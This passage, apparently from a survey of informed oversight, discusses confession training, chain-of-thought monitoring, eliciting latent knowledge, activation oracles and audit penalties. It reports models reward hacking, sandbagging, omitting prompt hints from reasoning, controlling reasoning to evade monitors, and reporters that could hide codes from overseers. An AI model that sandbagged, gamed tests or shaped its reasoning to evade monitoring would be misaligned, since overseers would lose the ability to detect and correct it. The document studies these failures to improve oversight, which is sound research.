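Barak and colleagues argue that even when a model has learned to fool the judge of its answers, honesty is usually easier than deception in its confessions. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling them, so the trick earns more reward on average. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But a model that knows which trick it used can point to it, and the judge can confirm a specific fault much more easily than it can find one. Honesty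 earns more reward in the confession if the judge confirms honest confessions more than 50% of the time.

One experiment used a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write texts in which each sentence had a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, for example "(12)", whatever the true count was. During training, the judge got worse at detecting answers that broke the rule. The same weak judge also assessed the confessions, but their accuracy rose and eventually approached 100%.

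This is encouraging for overseers who are weaker than the agent, but word counts are an easy case. Anyone can check a confession that the first sentence has the wrong number of words, but confirming that a research plan rests on a subtle misjudgement would be much harder. The argument mostly doesn't cover judges who can't verify the truth even after hearing it.

Barak and colleagues also tested kinds of misconduct that the training had not covered, comparing the model's confessions before and after training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to admit the misconduct and count it as a failure to meet an objective. The exception was a test for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation, where the model often admitted giving wrong answers without saying that it had done so to avoid a high score.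 Most of these cases were borderline, but the confessions left out the motive, which an overseer would most want to know.

Confession training informs the overseer but doesn't by itself correct the ratings. In the essay example, the copy still earns 0.8 and the confession earns a separate reward, so an agent trained this way would copy and then admit it. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions report misconduct after the fact and don't prevent it. The end of this section discusses whether a developer can safely use confessions to lower the ratings.

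### A model can report only what it recognises

Without special training, models are poor at predicting their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how they would behave in various situations, and their answers barely correlated with what they actually did (0.04 on average, where 1 is perfect). The models also understated their harmful behaviour. Asking which of two situations would bring out a behaviour more often raised the correlation to 0.22. But asking about AI assistants in general gave 0.16, so most of that correlation probably didn't come from self-knowledge.

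Those questions are about behaviour in a described situation, while a confession is about an answer the model has just given. Models still fail at confessing, even though it should be easier. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives the example of a model that falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it.

The same paper compares several ways of training a model to report on itself, using Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model. The tests covered behaviour such as lying under pressure and changing an answer to please the user. Each score is an AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

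| How the researchers questioned the model | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Asked the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Asked an assistant trained to be generally honest | 0.864 |
| Asked an assistant trained on checkable questions about its own behaviour | 0.877 |

Training a separate observer role inside the same model raised the score to 0.907 (see "Reading what the agent knows from its internal state"). Unlike honesty training, the method in the last row rewarded answers that matched the assistant's actual behaviour, which researchers sampled, so a sincere but mistaken answer earned less. Some of the tests were small, with only 40 cases of reward hacking, and the differences between the trained versions are modest, but all of the trained versions did clearly better than the untrained assistant.

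Honesty training can't make a model report mistakes it doesn't know it made. Barak and colleagues found that models more often failed to confess when they had broken an instruction through genuine confusion than when they had broken it on purpose. A mistake that left no trace in the agent creates no information gap between it and the overseer. Informed oversight is harder when a fact shaped the output but the model doesn't draw on it when reporting, because even a sincere confession can then leave a gap.

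Two other methods rely on honesty carrying over from easy cases to hard ones. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes Self-Report Fine-Tuning, which trains models to admit mistakes on simple factual questions. Afterwards, the models were also more willing to admit hidden aims in adversarial tests. The paper's own method trains an honest persona in a small set of additional weights. Developers switch the persona off while the main model works, then switch it on to review what the model did.

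Training the persona therefore can't change the main model's behaviour, whereas confession training might. But later training of the main model could still change what the persona reports, because the persona runs on top of the main model's weights.

### Why written reasoning can be informative

An agent's report comes after the work and responds to a question, but many current models also write out their reasoning (a "chain of thought") before they act. A monitor, usually another model, can read this reasoning and flag misconduct. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue for using and preserving this source of information.

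Part of their argument concerns the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To carry a result from a late layer back to an early one, the model has to write something down and read it again. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, which the model uses as scratch paper. Because models learn from human writing, people can by default understand what they write.

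On easier tasks a model could reason silently, but it often writes its reasoning down anyway. Korbak and colleagues consider this habit useful but less dependable than the model's need to write out its reasoning on harder tasks.

Developers usually reward a reasoning model's final result and leave its reasoning ungraded, so the reasoning can contain things that would lose reward if they appeared in the output. Models have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning before exploiting a flaw in their tests. Korbak and colleagues cite 2025 work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI as evidence that a monitor can catch more misconduct by reading the reasoning than by watching actions alone.

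OpenAI's later tests support this. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the safety testing of a model released in September, compares monitors that saw only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. Monitors were scored on both catching bad cases and clearing innocent ones, so flagging everything didn't help. Averaged over the tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only the actions.

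Seeing an agent's reasoning helps more with some kinds of misconduct than with others. Deleting someone's files without permission looks bad to anyone who sees the action. Sandbagging produces the same wrong answers as a lack of ability, so the difference may appear only in the reasoning.

The agent's written reasoning can be useful without being complete. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) distinguishes faithfulness, which requires the text to reflect everything the model computed, from monitorability, which requires only that a monitor can infer the property it is checking for. A model multiplying long numbers may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that already knows this doesn't need to see it.

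Even when a task requires written reasoning, the argument about transformers guarantees only that *some* of the reasoning appears in the text, and the incriminating part might be missing. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that this happens. Reasoning that looks innocent is therefore weaker evidence than reasoning that looks guilty.

### Whether it stays informative as models improve

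Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor a model's written reasoning fragile. New architectures might let models reason at length without writing anything, and training on results alone might make the written reasoning less like ordinary language. Rewarding reasoning for looking good can also make it less informative.

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. In September, however, it reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions also did worse with Astra. Monitors that saw only actions did better, although in one test this was only because Astra hid a violation less well.

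Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was often short or nearly empty, and when OpenAI compared reasoning of the same length, much of the gap disappeared, but not all of it. In one set of health questions, a hint in the prompt shifted the model's answers, but the model's reasoning justified them as if it had reached them independently and didn't mention the hint.

Astra can also complete more tasks without writing out its reasoning. The system card cites UK AI Security Institute results suggesting that the length of task a model can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

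OpenAI also tested how well models can control their reasoning when told to, for example by using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.5 Thinking had done so in only 1.7% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might be able to shape it to evade a monitor. The test measures only ability, though, and most of OpenAI's evidence of actual evasion comes from tests that told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so the risk may be mostly limited to misconduct that takes little reasoning.

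OpenAI released Astra partly because it behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. But a model that is harder to monitor will get fewer flags for the same behaviour, and it is unclear how much of the drop this explains. It probably explains less of the drop in openly destructive actions, which a monitor can recognise without reading the model's reasoning.

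Research on smaller models points the other way. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026), researchers edited a model's written steps and checked whether its answer followed the edit. On problems that needed several steps, larger models followed the edits more consistently, up to 14 billion parameters, the largest size tested. These results are compatible with OpenAI's because the small models couldn't solve the problems without writing out the steps, so they had to rely on the text. The experiments can't show what happens once a model no longer needs the text, and what Astra can do without written steps suggests that this is already the case for many tasks.

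Keeping reasoning out of the reward is not enough to protect it. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, yet the model's control over its reasoning rose during reinforcement learning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies flawed rewards for *outputs* as another threat, because they make the reasoning less informative. This is the problem of shared parameters again, since the same network produces both the reasoning and the outputs.

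Small amounts of direct pressure may do little harm. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning in some training runs for earlier models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, but saw no clear loss of monitorability. An outside assessment, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused the reviewer.

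Training may also be able to make a model's reasoning *more* informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for high mutual information between their reasoning and their output, meaning that the reasoning makes the output much easier to predict. In three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative, this reversed most or all of the loss. It also helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in models that had not been degraded.

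The method resembles the Info term in Christiano's formula, but it measures information about the output rather than about the output's value. Reasoning that let a monitor predict every word of an essay would score highly, even if it did not include the fact that the essay was copied. The improvement in predicting unsafe behaviour is therefore the more important result, and a developer who tries the method should measure that improvement too.

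### What to read, what to reward and what to leave out

A developer has to decide who sees each thing the agent produces and, separately, what the agent is rewarded for. The evidence so far favours the following arrangement.

| What the agent produces | Who reads it | What to reward it for |
|---|---|---|
| Output and actions | The overseer and a monitor | The overseer's best estimate of their true value |
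| Report or confession | The overseer | Accuracy only |
| Written reasoning | A monitor | Nothing directly |

Monitors should get both the actions and the reasoning. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, monitors given the actions did much better than those given only the reasoning, and the model almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that was given everything. Confessions are a useful addition to reasoning but a poor replacement for it. When Barak and colleagues gave monitors confessions instead of reasoning, the monitors often did worse, though in some tests confessions helped. Reasoning can reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about, while a confession can be available even when a model writes no reasoning.

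Deciding how to use the evidence is difficult. If a confession lowers the rating of the output it describes, the agent in the essay example loses 0.6 by confessing. Ideally it responds by writing original essays, as in Christiano's variant, but a model that uses the same weights to write essays and to report on them might learn to confess less. For this reason, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* advises against using its observer's reports to train the assistant. The same caution applies to monitors that read reasoning, because penalising every run they flag rewards reasoning that doesn't get flagged.

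A more cautious use is to improve the overseer's checks. If a confession or a monitor reveals that an agent passed a programming test by exploiting a loophole, the developer can close the loophole for all later runs without penalising that run. The agent then loses reward for exploiting the loophole, whether or not it admits to it, much as in Saunders's scheme. Some of the pressure remains. Korbak and colleagues point out that if developers keep fixing only the problems that reasoning reveals, more and more of the remaining problems will be ones it doesn't reveal.

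Leaving reasoning ungraded also has a drawback. Korbak and colleagues think training the reasoning process directly might make some models safer, and that a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a large gain in alignment. They make no recommendation on whether to show reasoning to users. Users could report problems, but their complaints might push developers to make the reasoning look safe. A developer who changes how reasoning is trained should measure monitorability before and after, and keep earlier versions of the model to return to if monitorability falls.

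Guan and colleagues traced an apparent drop in monitorability during one training run to random noise. The model had almost stopped sandbagging, so the test was scoring monitors on chance errors that only looked like sandbagging. The team now leaves out results when too few cases show a real effect, and OpenAI used the corrected method for Astra.

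## Reading what the agent knows from its internal state

Reports and written reasoning contain only what the agent puts into words. An overseer can also inspect the computation directly, which in the oracle model meant reading a log of the agent's lookups.

A neural network's nearest equivalent to that log is its activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes an input. They are easy to record but hard to interpret, because training adjusts a network until its outputs score well, whether or not a person could understand the numbers in between. If an agent copied its essay from an obscure book, that fact may be spread across thousands of activations that also serve other purposes. The overseer needs something that can use the activations to answer questions about the output, and somebody has to train it without already knowing the answers.

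### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study this translation problem. Latent knowledge means facts that a model represents internally and uses but doesn't state. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. It chooses its actions in three steps:

1. A model called the predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
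2. People judge how good the predicted video looks, and another model learns to imitate their judgements.
3. The system searches for the actions with the best-looking predicted video and carries them out.

Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the predicted video. One sequence might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look perfect, so the search might choose that sequence. This is the same failure as in the CUDA example, where training rewarded a log that looked good.

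But the predictor must have taken the picture into account, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show. So the information is somewhere in its activations. Christiano and his co-authors propose giving the predictor a second output, called the reporter, which reads those activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the trick works.

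"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also recommends installing more cameras but advises against relying on them, because the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

### Two reporters that fit the same data

The obvious way to train the reporter is to ask it about simple scenes, in which people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly about complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two very different reporters that this training could produce:

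- The *direct translator* finds the predictor's own representation of the facts and puts it into words. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
- The *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions from the predictor. It works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

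Suppose people label 1,000 simple scenes correctly. Both reporters then score 1,000 out of 1,000, so training on the labels doesn't favor either. If people mislabel ten scenes, the direct translator scores 990, while the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and still scores 1,000. In the scene with the picture in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe, so the search can again choose plans that fool people.

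Christiano and colleagues consider it unclear whether training would find the human simulator or a different reporter, and they look for a training method that works even in the worst case. One of them proposes a method, and another tries to describe a plausible situation in which it fails. A failure counts only if the model understands the question, has the information to answer it, and still gives a clearly wrong answer. They use this strict standard because a method that works on today's systems might stop working soon after AI systems surpass people, leaving little time to find another. Such a counterexample shows that a method *can* fail, but gives little information about how often it will.

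### Labels from people who know the trick

One remedy is to get labels from someone who knows more than the viewer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the viewer, and then labels the scene truthfully. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator uses number 9, but the viewer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this viewer mislabels the scene, so training now favours the direct translator.

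It equally favours a reporter that simulates a more careful viewer who checks all 100 weaknesses. That reporter gets every label right but still fails when the AI system exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows.

Developers could respond by giving the operator AI assistants that do science and explain their findings. But training a network to predict something may take far less computing power than training one that can also explain it. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold, with a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If explanation takes much more computing power, the operator's knowledge will lag behind the predictor's, and a reporter that simulates the best-informed person available will fit all the labels.

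ARC concluded that better data alone probably wouldn't be enough. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's 2022 call for solutions, says the training method probably has to depend on what happens inside the reporter as well as on its answers.

### Penalties on how the reporter works

A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, which seems much more complex than looking up a fact, so a penalty on complexity might favour translation. But the complexity of simulating a person stays the same as the predictor grows, while the complexity of translation may increase. Suppose simulation has a complexity of 100 units, and translation has a complexity of 10 units for a small predictor and 1,000 for a very large one. The penalty would favour translation for the small predictor but the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter, for the large one.

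Another proposal uses the order of the predictor's computations. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, but the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the diamond's location. The developer could therefore penalise reporters that rely on results computed late.

In the counterexample, a careful thief first makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond, and will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. At that point, the predictor has not yet computed whether the theft will happen, but it already predicts with certainty that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter trained to answer early can use that prediction to output "safe" at once.

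### The reporter that picks a story at random

In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for new proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* covers 197 entries, of which 32 won between $5,000 and $20,000. Most of them explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

Several entries started from two situations that produce identical videos. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other, a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, while the direct translator gives different answers. So the developer could reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

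A reporter can earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers. Suppose people who see a certain video would put the chance of tampering at 10%. The reporter can use an arbitrary digit in the activations to select 10% of such cases and report tampering in those. Its answers vary with the internal state, and each one fits the video, but they contain no information about which cases involve tampering. The proposal to reward an agent for high entropy had the same weakness, since the agent could use its shortcut with a random seed.

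A stronger version rewards the reporter only if its answers are useful to a second model. In the most common form, the second model uses the answers to guess the predictor's activations. Random stories would help little, but the reporter could turn its answers into a code, in which a choice of words or an invented detail conveys something to the second model that is unrelated to its meaning. Even if developers restricted the reporter to short answers and checked that they were consistent, it could still hide its code in facts that the video doesn't settle, including whether any tampering took place.

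ARC gave prizes to proposals that it could defeat only with this last counterexample, because it needs the extra pessimistic assumption that such a code takes little computation to produce. Whether real models would do anything like this was then a theoretical question. Decoders trained in almost exactly this way now provide some evidence, described under "Useful explanations with invented details".

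### Where ARC's work stands in 2026

ARC also looked for a way to avoid translation. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, ARC aims to distinguish cases where the predictor expects the diamond to stay in the vault from cases where it expects someone to tamper with the cameras. ARC hopes to understand why the video usually shows a diamond, and to raise an alarm when it shows one for a different reason.

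This work is now mostly on hold. ARC's 2026 agenda lists it as optional, and the researcher who set out the agenda says they have no idea how it would work in detail and that nobody has yet turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture. The agenda doesn't include training a reporter either. ARC is working on the more basic step of explaining a network's behaviour by analysing its weights instead of running it on examples.

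One of ARC's best results is a method for estimating the average output of a simple kind of network with random weights, using less computing power than running the network on a sample of inputs. *ARC's research agenda* (2026), an outside critique, calls this the agenda's one concrete result. The method is still a long way from reading latent knowledge, because any latent knowledge would be part of the structure that training adds, which a random network lacks.

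In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former ARC researcher doubts that ARC's plan can separate what needs explaining from what doesn't. ARC once expected to accept some regularities without explanation, such as a chess program valuing a queen at nine pawns. But an overseer who accepts that might equally accept "the model tells the truth", which is the claim in doubt. In a 2026 reply, someone at ARC wrote that ARC no longer makes this exception. It now aims to explain everything that follows from the computation itself and to take only facts about the outside data as given. This answers the objection in principle but makes the task more ambitious.

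Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He is confident that good explanations of neural networks exist, but thinks it less likely than not that finding them is feasible. He sees a significant chance that, if the plan is going to fail, this will become clear within 6 to 12 months. Meanwhile, developers who want to read their agents' internal states have to use methods that may well work but have no worst-case guarantee.

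### Activation oracles

The most direct of these methods is to train a language model to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues did this with four models of different sizes in *Activation Oracles* (2025). An activation oracle is typically a copy of the model under study with a small set of additional weights. The researchers include placeholder tokens in the question and, at those positions, add the studied model's recorded activations to the oracle's own. The oracle then answers in ordinary language.

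The researchers trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. Some asked about hidden instructions given to the model, such as to speak like a pirate. Others asked yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest asked for the words just before or after the recorded activations. The researchers knew the right answer to every question.

They then tested the oracles on models that keep secrets. In one test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. In another, a model followed coded instructions that it wouldn't reveal, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, clever prompting still worked better than the oracle.

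The oracle usually failed, but it sometimes recovered the model's latent knowledge of the word, which never appeared in the text. The oracle had not seen activations from a secret-keeping model in training.

Later work found that oracles are hard to rely on. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training in four ways, which made the oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. The method is known to produce vague and invented answers. Oracles are also hard to evaluate, because an oracle may recover the text the model was reading and answer from that. It would then add nothing to an ordinary transcript monitor, much as the human simulator uses the predictor's activations only to recover the video.

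The answers also give no sign of how certain the oracle is. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. The researchers who ran those tests suggest asking yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, or reading the oracle's score for each answer.

### Useful explanations with invented details

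*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a decoder that, unlike oracles, doesn't need training questions with known answers. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The closer the reconstruction, the higher the reward. This method closely resembles the contest proposal in which a second model uses the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's activations.

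In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four such decoders that Anthropic had released. A language model that saw only a decoder's description could answer questions about features of the original text, such as its topic or tense, with 79% to 86% accuracy. It could also pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

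But between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions had no support in the text or contradicted it. One text stated that Jonn Hart is a stage name and gave the singer's real name. The description was right that the text was about somebody's real name, but it gave several wrong names that conflicted with one another.

The researchers then trained three decoders of their own. As the reconstructions improved, the descriptions became more useful, but they also contained more unsupported claims and badly written sentences. This can happen because the reward favors any wording that helps the second model, and a false name may help by indicating that the activation has to do with names. The experiment shows that, in practice, a description can be useful to another model without being true. It doesn't show that the decoders developed a deliberate code.

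The true error rate for claims about latent knowledge may be lower than these figures, because Lek and colleagues checked each claim against the text that the model had read. If the model had inferred that a user was lying, a correct description of that inference might count as unsupported. But an overseer who can't tell correct claims of this kind from invented ones gains little from them. The researchers also tried a different reward, which takes into account the whole range of activations that a description could fit. It kept much of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

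### Decoders with blind spots

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on activations from the particular model it will inspect can backfire. They trained oracles on models that kept a secret word, and these oracles became worse at reporting that particular word. The word was still detectable inside the oracle but didn't reach its answer.

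MINT's *Alignment and Control* (2026), a research digest, describes the same pattern in models with a trained behaviour involving Italian food or submarines. An oracle trained on the Italian-food models detected their behaviour with about 0.19 accuracy, while a control oracle reached 0.65. On the submarine models, the oracle trained on them scored about 0.03, while the others scored about 0.7.

A likely explanation is that the oracle learns to ignore the hidden fact because it is present in every training example but the correct answers never mention it. This is a problem for informed oversight, since a developer who keeps retraining the decoder to match the current agent may teach it to overlook whatever the agent always conceals. It would be safer to also keep a decoder trained on an earlier version of the agent, and investigate when the two decoders disagree. Karvonen and colleagues trained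 their oracles only on the original models, which did not yet contain the secrets.

### An observer that shares the agent's weights

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* uses the agent's own network to read its internal state. Chat models distinguish between roles such as user and assistant. The researchers added another role to Qwen3.6-27B, the observer, which only answers questions about the assistant. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant and has access to the activations behind the assistant's answers. The assistant doesn't see the questions put to the observer or the observer's answers.

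The training questions have answers that the researchers can check against what the assistant actually does. About 50,000 examples, half of each kind, taught the observer its role:

- *Behaviour prediction.* The observer sees a user's request and has to predict something about the assistant's answer, such as its opening words. The researchers sampled five answers from the assistant, and another model wrote questions and correct replies from them.
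- *Hidden traits.* The researchers secretly told the assistant to adopt a trait, such as the tone of a disappointed museum guide. The observer sees the conversation without this instruction and has to describe what the assistant did, for instance whether it followed the user's request.

A further stage of reinforcement learning taught the observer to reason before answering. For many questions, it had to predict how often the assistant would show some behaviour if the request were slightly different. Its reward was 1 − (p − y)², where p is the predicted frequency and y is the measured frequency. When the behaviour occurs 20% of the time, a prediction of 20% gets a reward of 1 and a prediction of 50% gets 0.91, so the observer does best by giving its honest estimate. Throughout training, the researchers also pulled the assistant's answers back towards those of the original model.

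They tested the observer on five kinds of misconduct that the training hadn't targeted:

- agreeing with a user's moral opinion against the assistant's own judgement
- giving a false answer to a science question after the user mentions a harmful purpose
- cheating on programming tests
- claiming to have run code or to be human
- letting irrelevant values influence an estimate.

To decide whether the assistant believed its answer was false, the researchers first asked it the same question neutrally. In one case the assistant chose answer B in 12 of 15 neutral trials, but when the user claimed to be designing a weapon, it chose A in four trials out of five. The researchers counted answer A as a lie, whether or not it was correct. The label therefore depends on what the assistant normally says, which is one reasonable way to decide what it believes, but not the only one.

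The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over the five tests.

| Method | What it has access to | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Observer role | Transcript and the assistant's own computation | 0.907 |
| Assistant after honesty training | Transcript and its own computation | 0.864 |
| Outside monitor (GLM-5.3, untrained) | Transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | Activations | 0.796 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | Transcript | 0.684 |
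| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | Transcript | 0.647 |

The observer's lead over honesty training depends heavily on one test. In it, the assistant is asked for an estimate, such as the number of spots on all the world's giraffes, and told that a bad cause will receive a donation if the estimate is above some threshold. The assistant's estimates tend to fall. The observer scored 0.890 at predicting such shifts, while the best honesty-trained model scored 0.767, even when also prompted to be honest. On the other four tests combined, the observer and the prompted model each scored about 0.91. The giraffe test is also the closest to the observer's training, since it requires predicting how the assistant's behaviour would change.

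Training the observer also made the assistant easier to monitor by other means. When the researchers asked the retrained assistant about its conduct, the average score rose from 0.776 to 0.892. In the test on moral opinions, the score for activation oracles rose from 0.638 to 0.829, whereas honesty training had not changed it. These results suggest that observer training changed the assistant's internal representations and made them easier to read, though the researchers couldn't rule out other explanations.

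The assistant's behaviour changed too. In a check on the training prompts, its answers had become shorter, and only 70% of the behaviour predictions the observer had learned still matched them. A developer using this method would have to update the training data as the agent changes.

### Evidence for privileged access

The observer might have done well because it has access to the assistant's computation, or because its training data would teach any model to spot misconduct. To test this, the researchers trained Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super on the same data. Both are larger than Qwen3.6-27B but don't share its weights. If the data explained the result, these models should have done at least as well. Their much lower scores, 0.684 and 0.647, suggest that the observer has privileged access, meaning it can use information about the assistant that isn't available to an outsider.

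The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two trained outside models were poor monitors even for outside models. GLM-5.3, an outside model with no special training, scored 0.828, and against that score the observer's advantage shrinks from more than 0.2 to about 0.08. The training may have suited the other two models badly. Testing each of them before and after training would show whether the data helped or harmed it. The reported score for Inkling-Small is also uncertain, since the paper's appendix gives 0.663 for the best version.

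Another test in the same study gives some independent support. Each method was given only a user's request and answered multiple-choice questions about the reply the assistant would write. The activation oracle got 71% right, the observer 63% and the assistant itself 58%. GLM-5.3 got 48%, and an outside model trained on the observer's data got 43%. Here the methods with access to the assistant's computation did clearly better than the two models without it. The observer doesn't always do better than the oracle, although this oracle had been trained to predict replies.

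The paper cites mixed evidence on whether models predict their own behaviour better than other models can. Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that they do, but Zeng and colleagues found in 2026 that models trained to predict themselves don't always have this advantage.

An observer with the same weights as the agent has privileged access to what the agent knows, but training that makes the agent deceptive could also affect the observer. Developers therefore have a reason to run an outside monitor as well, which has less access but whose weights the agent's training can't change.

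### Questions whose answers nobody can check

The results come from one model with 27 billion parameters, which answered without written reasoning. The researchers didn't compare the observer with a monitor that reads such reasoning. The 40 cases in the reward-hacking test came from only 20 attempts, so the difference between the observer's 0.985 and the prompted honest model's 0.965 is weak evidence that the observer is better.

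When the observer reasoned before answering, its average fell to 0.823, about the same as the 0.822 that GLM-5.3 achieved with reasoning. The researchers suspect the answer format caused the drop, because a model that reasons has to state a single probability, while they can read finer differences in confidence from an immediate answer. Nobody has measured the accuracy of the observer's free-form answers, such as explanations of a suspicion, since all the tests used questions with a fixed set of answers.

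A deeper limit is that the training questions need answers the researchers can check, such as whether the assistant opens with a joke or how often it changes its answer under pressure. They can't check in the same way what the assistant has noticed about a research plan that no expert fully understands. To answer that kind of question, the observer has to generalize from the ones they can check, which gives rise to the reporter problem.

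The observer's labels are better than those in the diamond example because they come from the assistant's behaviour rather than from what people believe about it, so an observer that repeated people's mistakes would lose reward. But the researchers acknowledge that the observer may have learned only to predict the assistant's behaviour, and may be unable to report internal states that aren't reflected in the assistant's outputs. Such an observer would fit the training data as well as one that reports what the assistant knows. The two would differ if the assistant had detected a hidden flaw that never affected the behaviour the researchers sampled.

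Researchers can get closer to this case by planting a fact, as they did with the secret words, so that they know the answer even though the transcript doesn't reveal it. The observer hasn't yet been tested this way on models with hidden objectives. Even a good result wouldn't answer the objection to the human operator who labels their own tricks, because the planted facts are all ones that people could think of and understand.

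## Penalising misconduct that audits only sometimes catch

Reports, written reasoning and activation decoders are attempts to narrow the information gap. In another approach, the gap remains, but the overseer audits outputs as well as it can and imposes a heavy penalty whenever it finds misconduct. If the penalty is heavy enough, cheating lowers the agent's average reward, even though most cheating goes unnoticed.

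### The deterrence condition

Suppose that cheating earns an agent g more than honest work if nobody notices, and that an audit catches it with probability p. An agent that gets caught loses the gain and ends up P below the honest reward. On average, cheating changes its reward by

(1 − p)g − pP,

which is negative when

P > g(1 − p)/p.

For a gain of 1 and a 1% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 99. Out of 100 attempts to cheat, 99 succeed and earn 1 each, so the penalty for the remaining one has to cancel them all. (If the agent keeps its gain when caught, the threshold is g/p, or 100.)

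| Chance of catching a cheat | Penalty needed for a gain of 1 |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 1 |
| 10% | more than 9 |
| 1% | more than 99 |
| 0.01% | more than 9,999 |

Jeremy Bentham stated the principle for criminal law in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), writing that punishment must increase in magnitude "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty". For offences that indicate a habit, such as counterfeiting, he held that the punishment should also outweigh the profit from earlier offences that the offender probably got away with, like the 99 successful attempts above. He added that punishment should never be heavier than these rules require.

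### Auditing a library

Saunders applied the principle to informed oversight and called it "improbable oversight". The overseer needs some probability above zero, however small, of detecting a forbidden output, and it sets a penalty inversely proportional to that probability.

Suppose an agent writes essays using a library of 10,000 books, and the overseer compares each essay with 100 books chosen at random. If an essay is copied from one book, the overseer has a 1% chance of finding the source, so a penalty of just over 99 times the gain is enough to deter copying, even if the overseer doesn't know which book to look for. But if the agent blends two books so that the overseer can recognise the copying only if the sample includes both, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000, and the penalty has to be about 10,000 times the gain.

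The scheme extends to other faults if the overseer can describe a set of hints that always includes at least one that would expose the fault. In the library example, the hints are books. Saunders also suggests random locations in the agent's memory, or random strings of text that might happen to explain the deception. Most strings would be gibberish, but a few might convince the overseer that a harmless output was forbidden.

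An output could count as forbidden if some hint would show that it is worse than it first appears. In a milder version, the agent may attach a report, and the overseer penalises the agent only if a hint reveals something worse than the agent reported. The agent can then avoid the penalty by disclosing the flaw.

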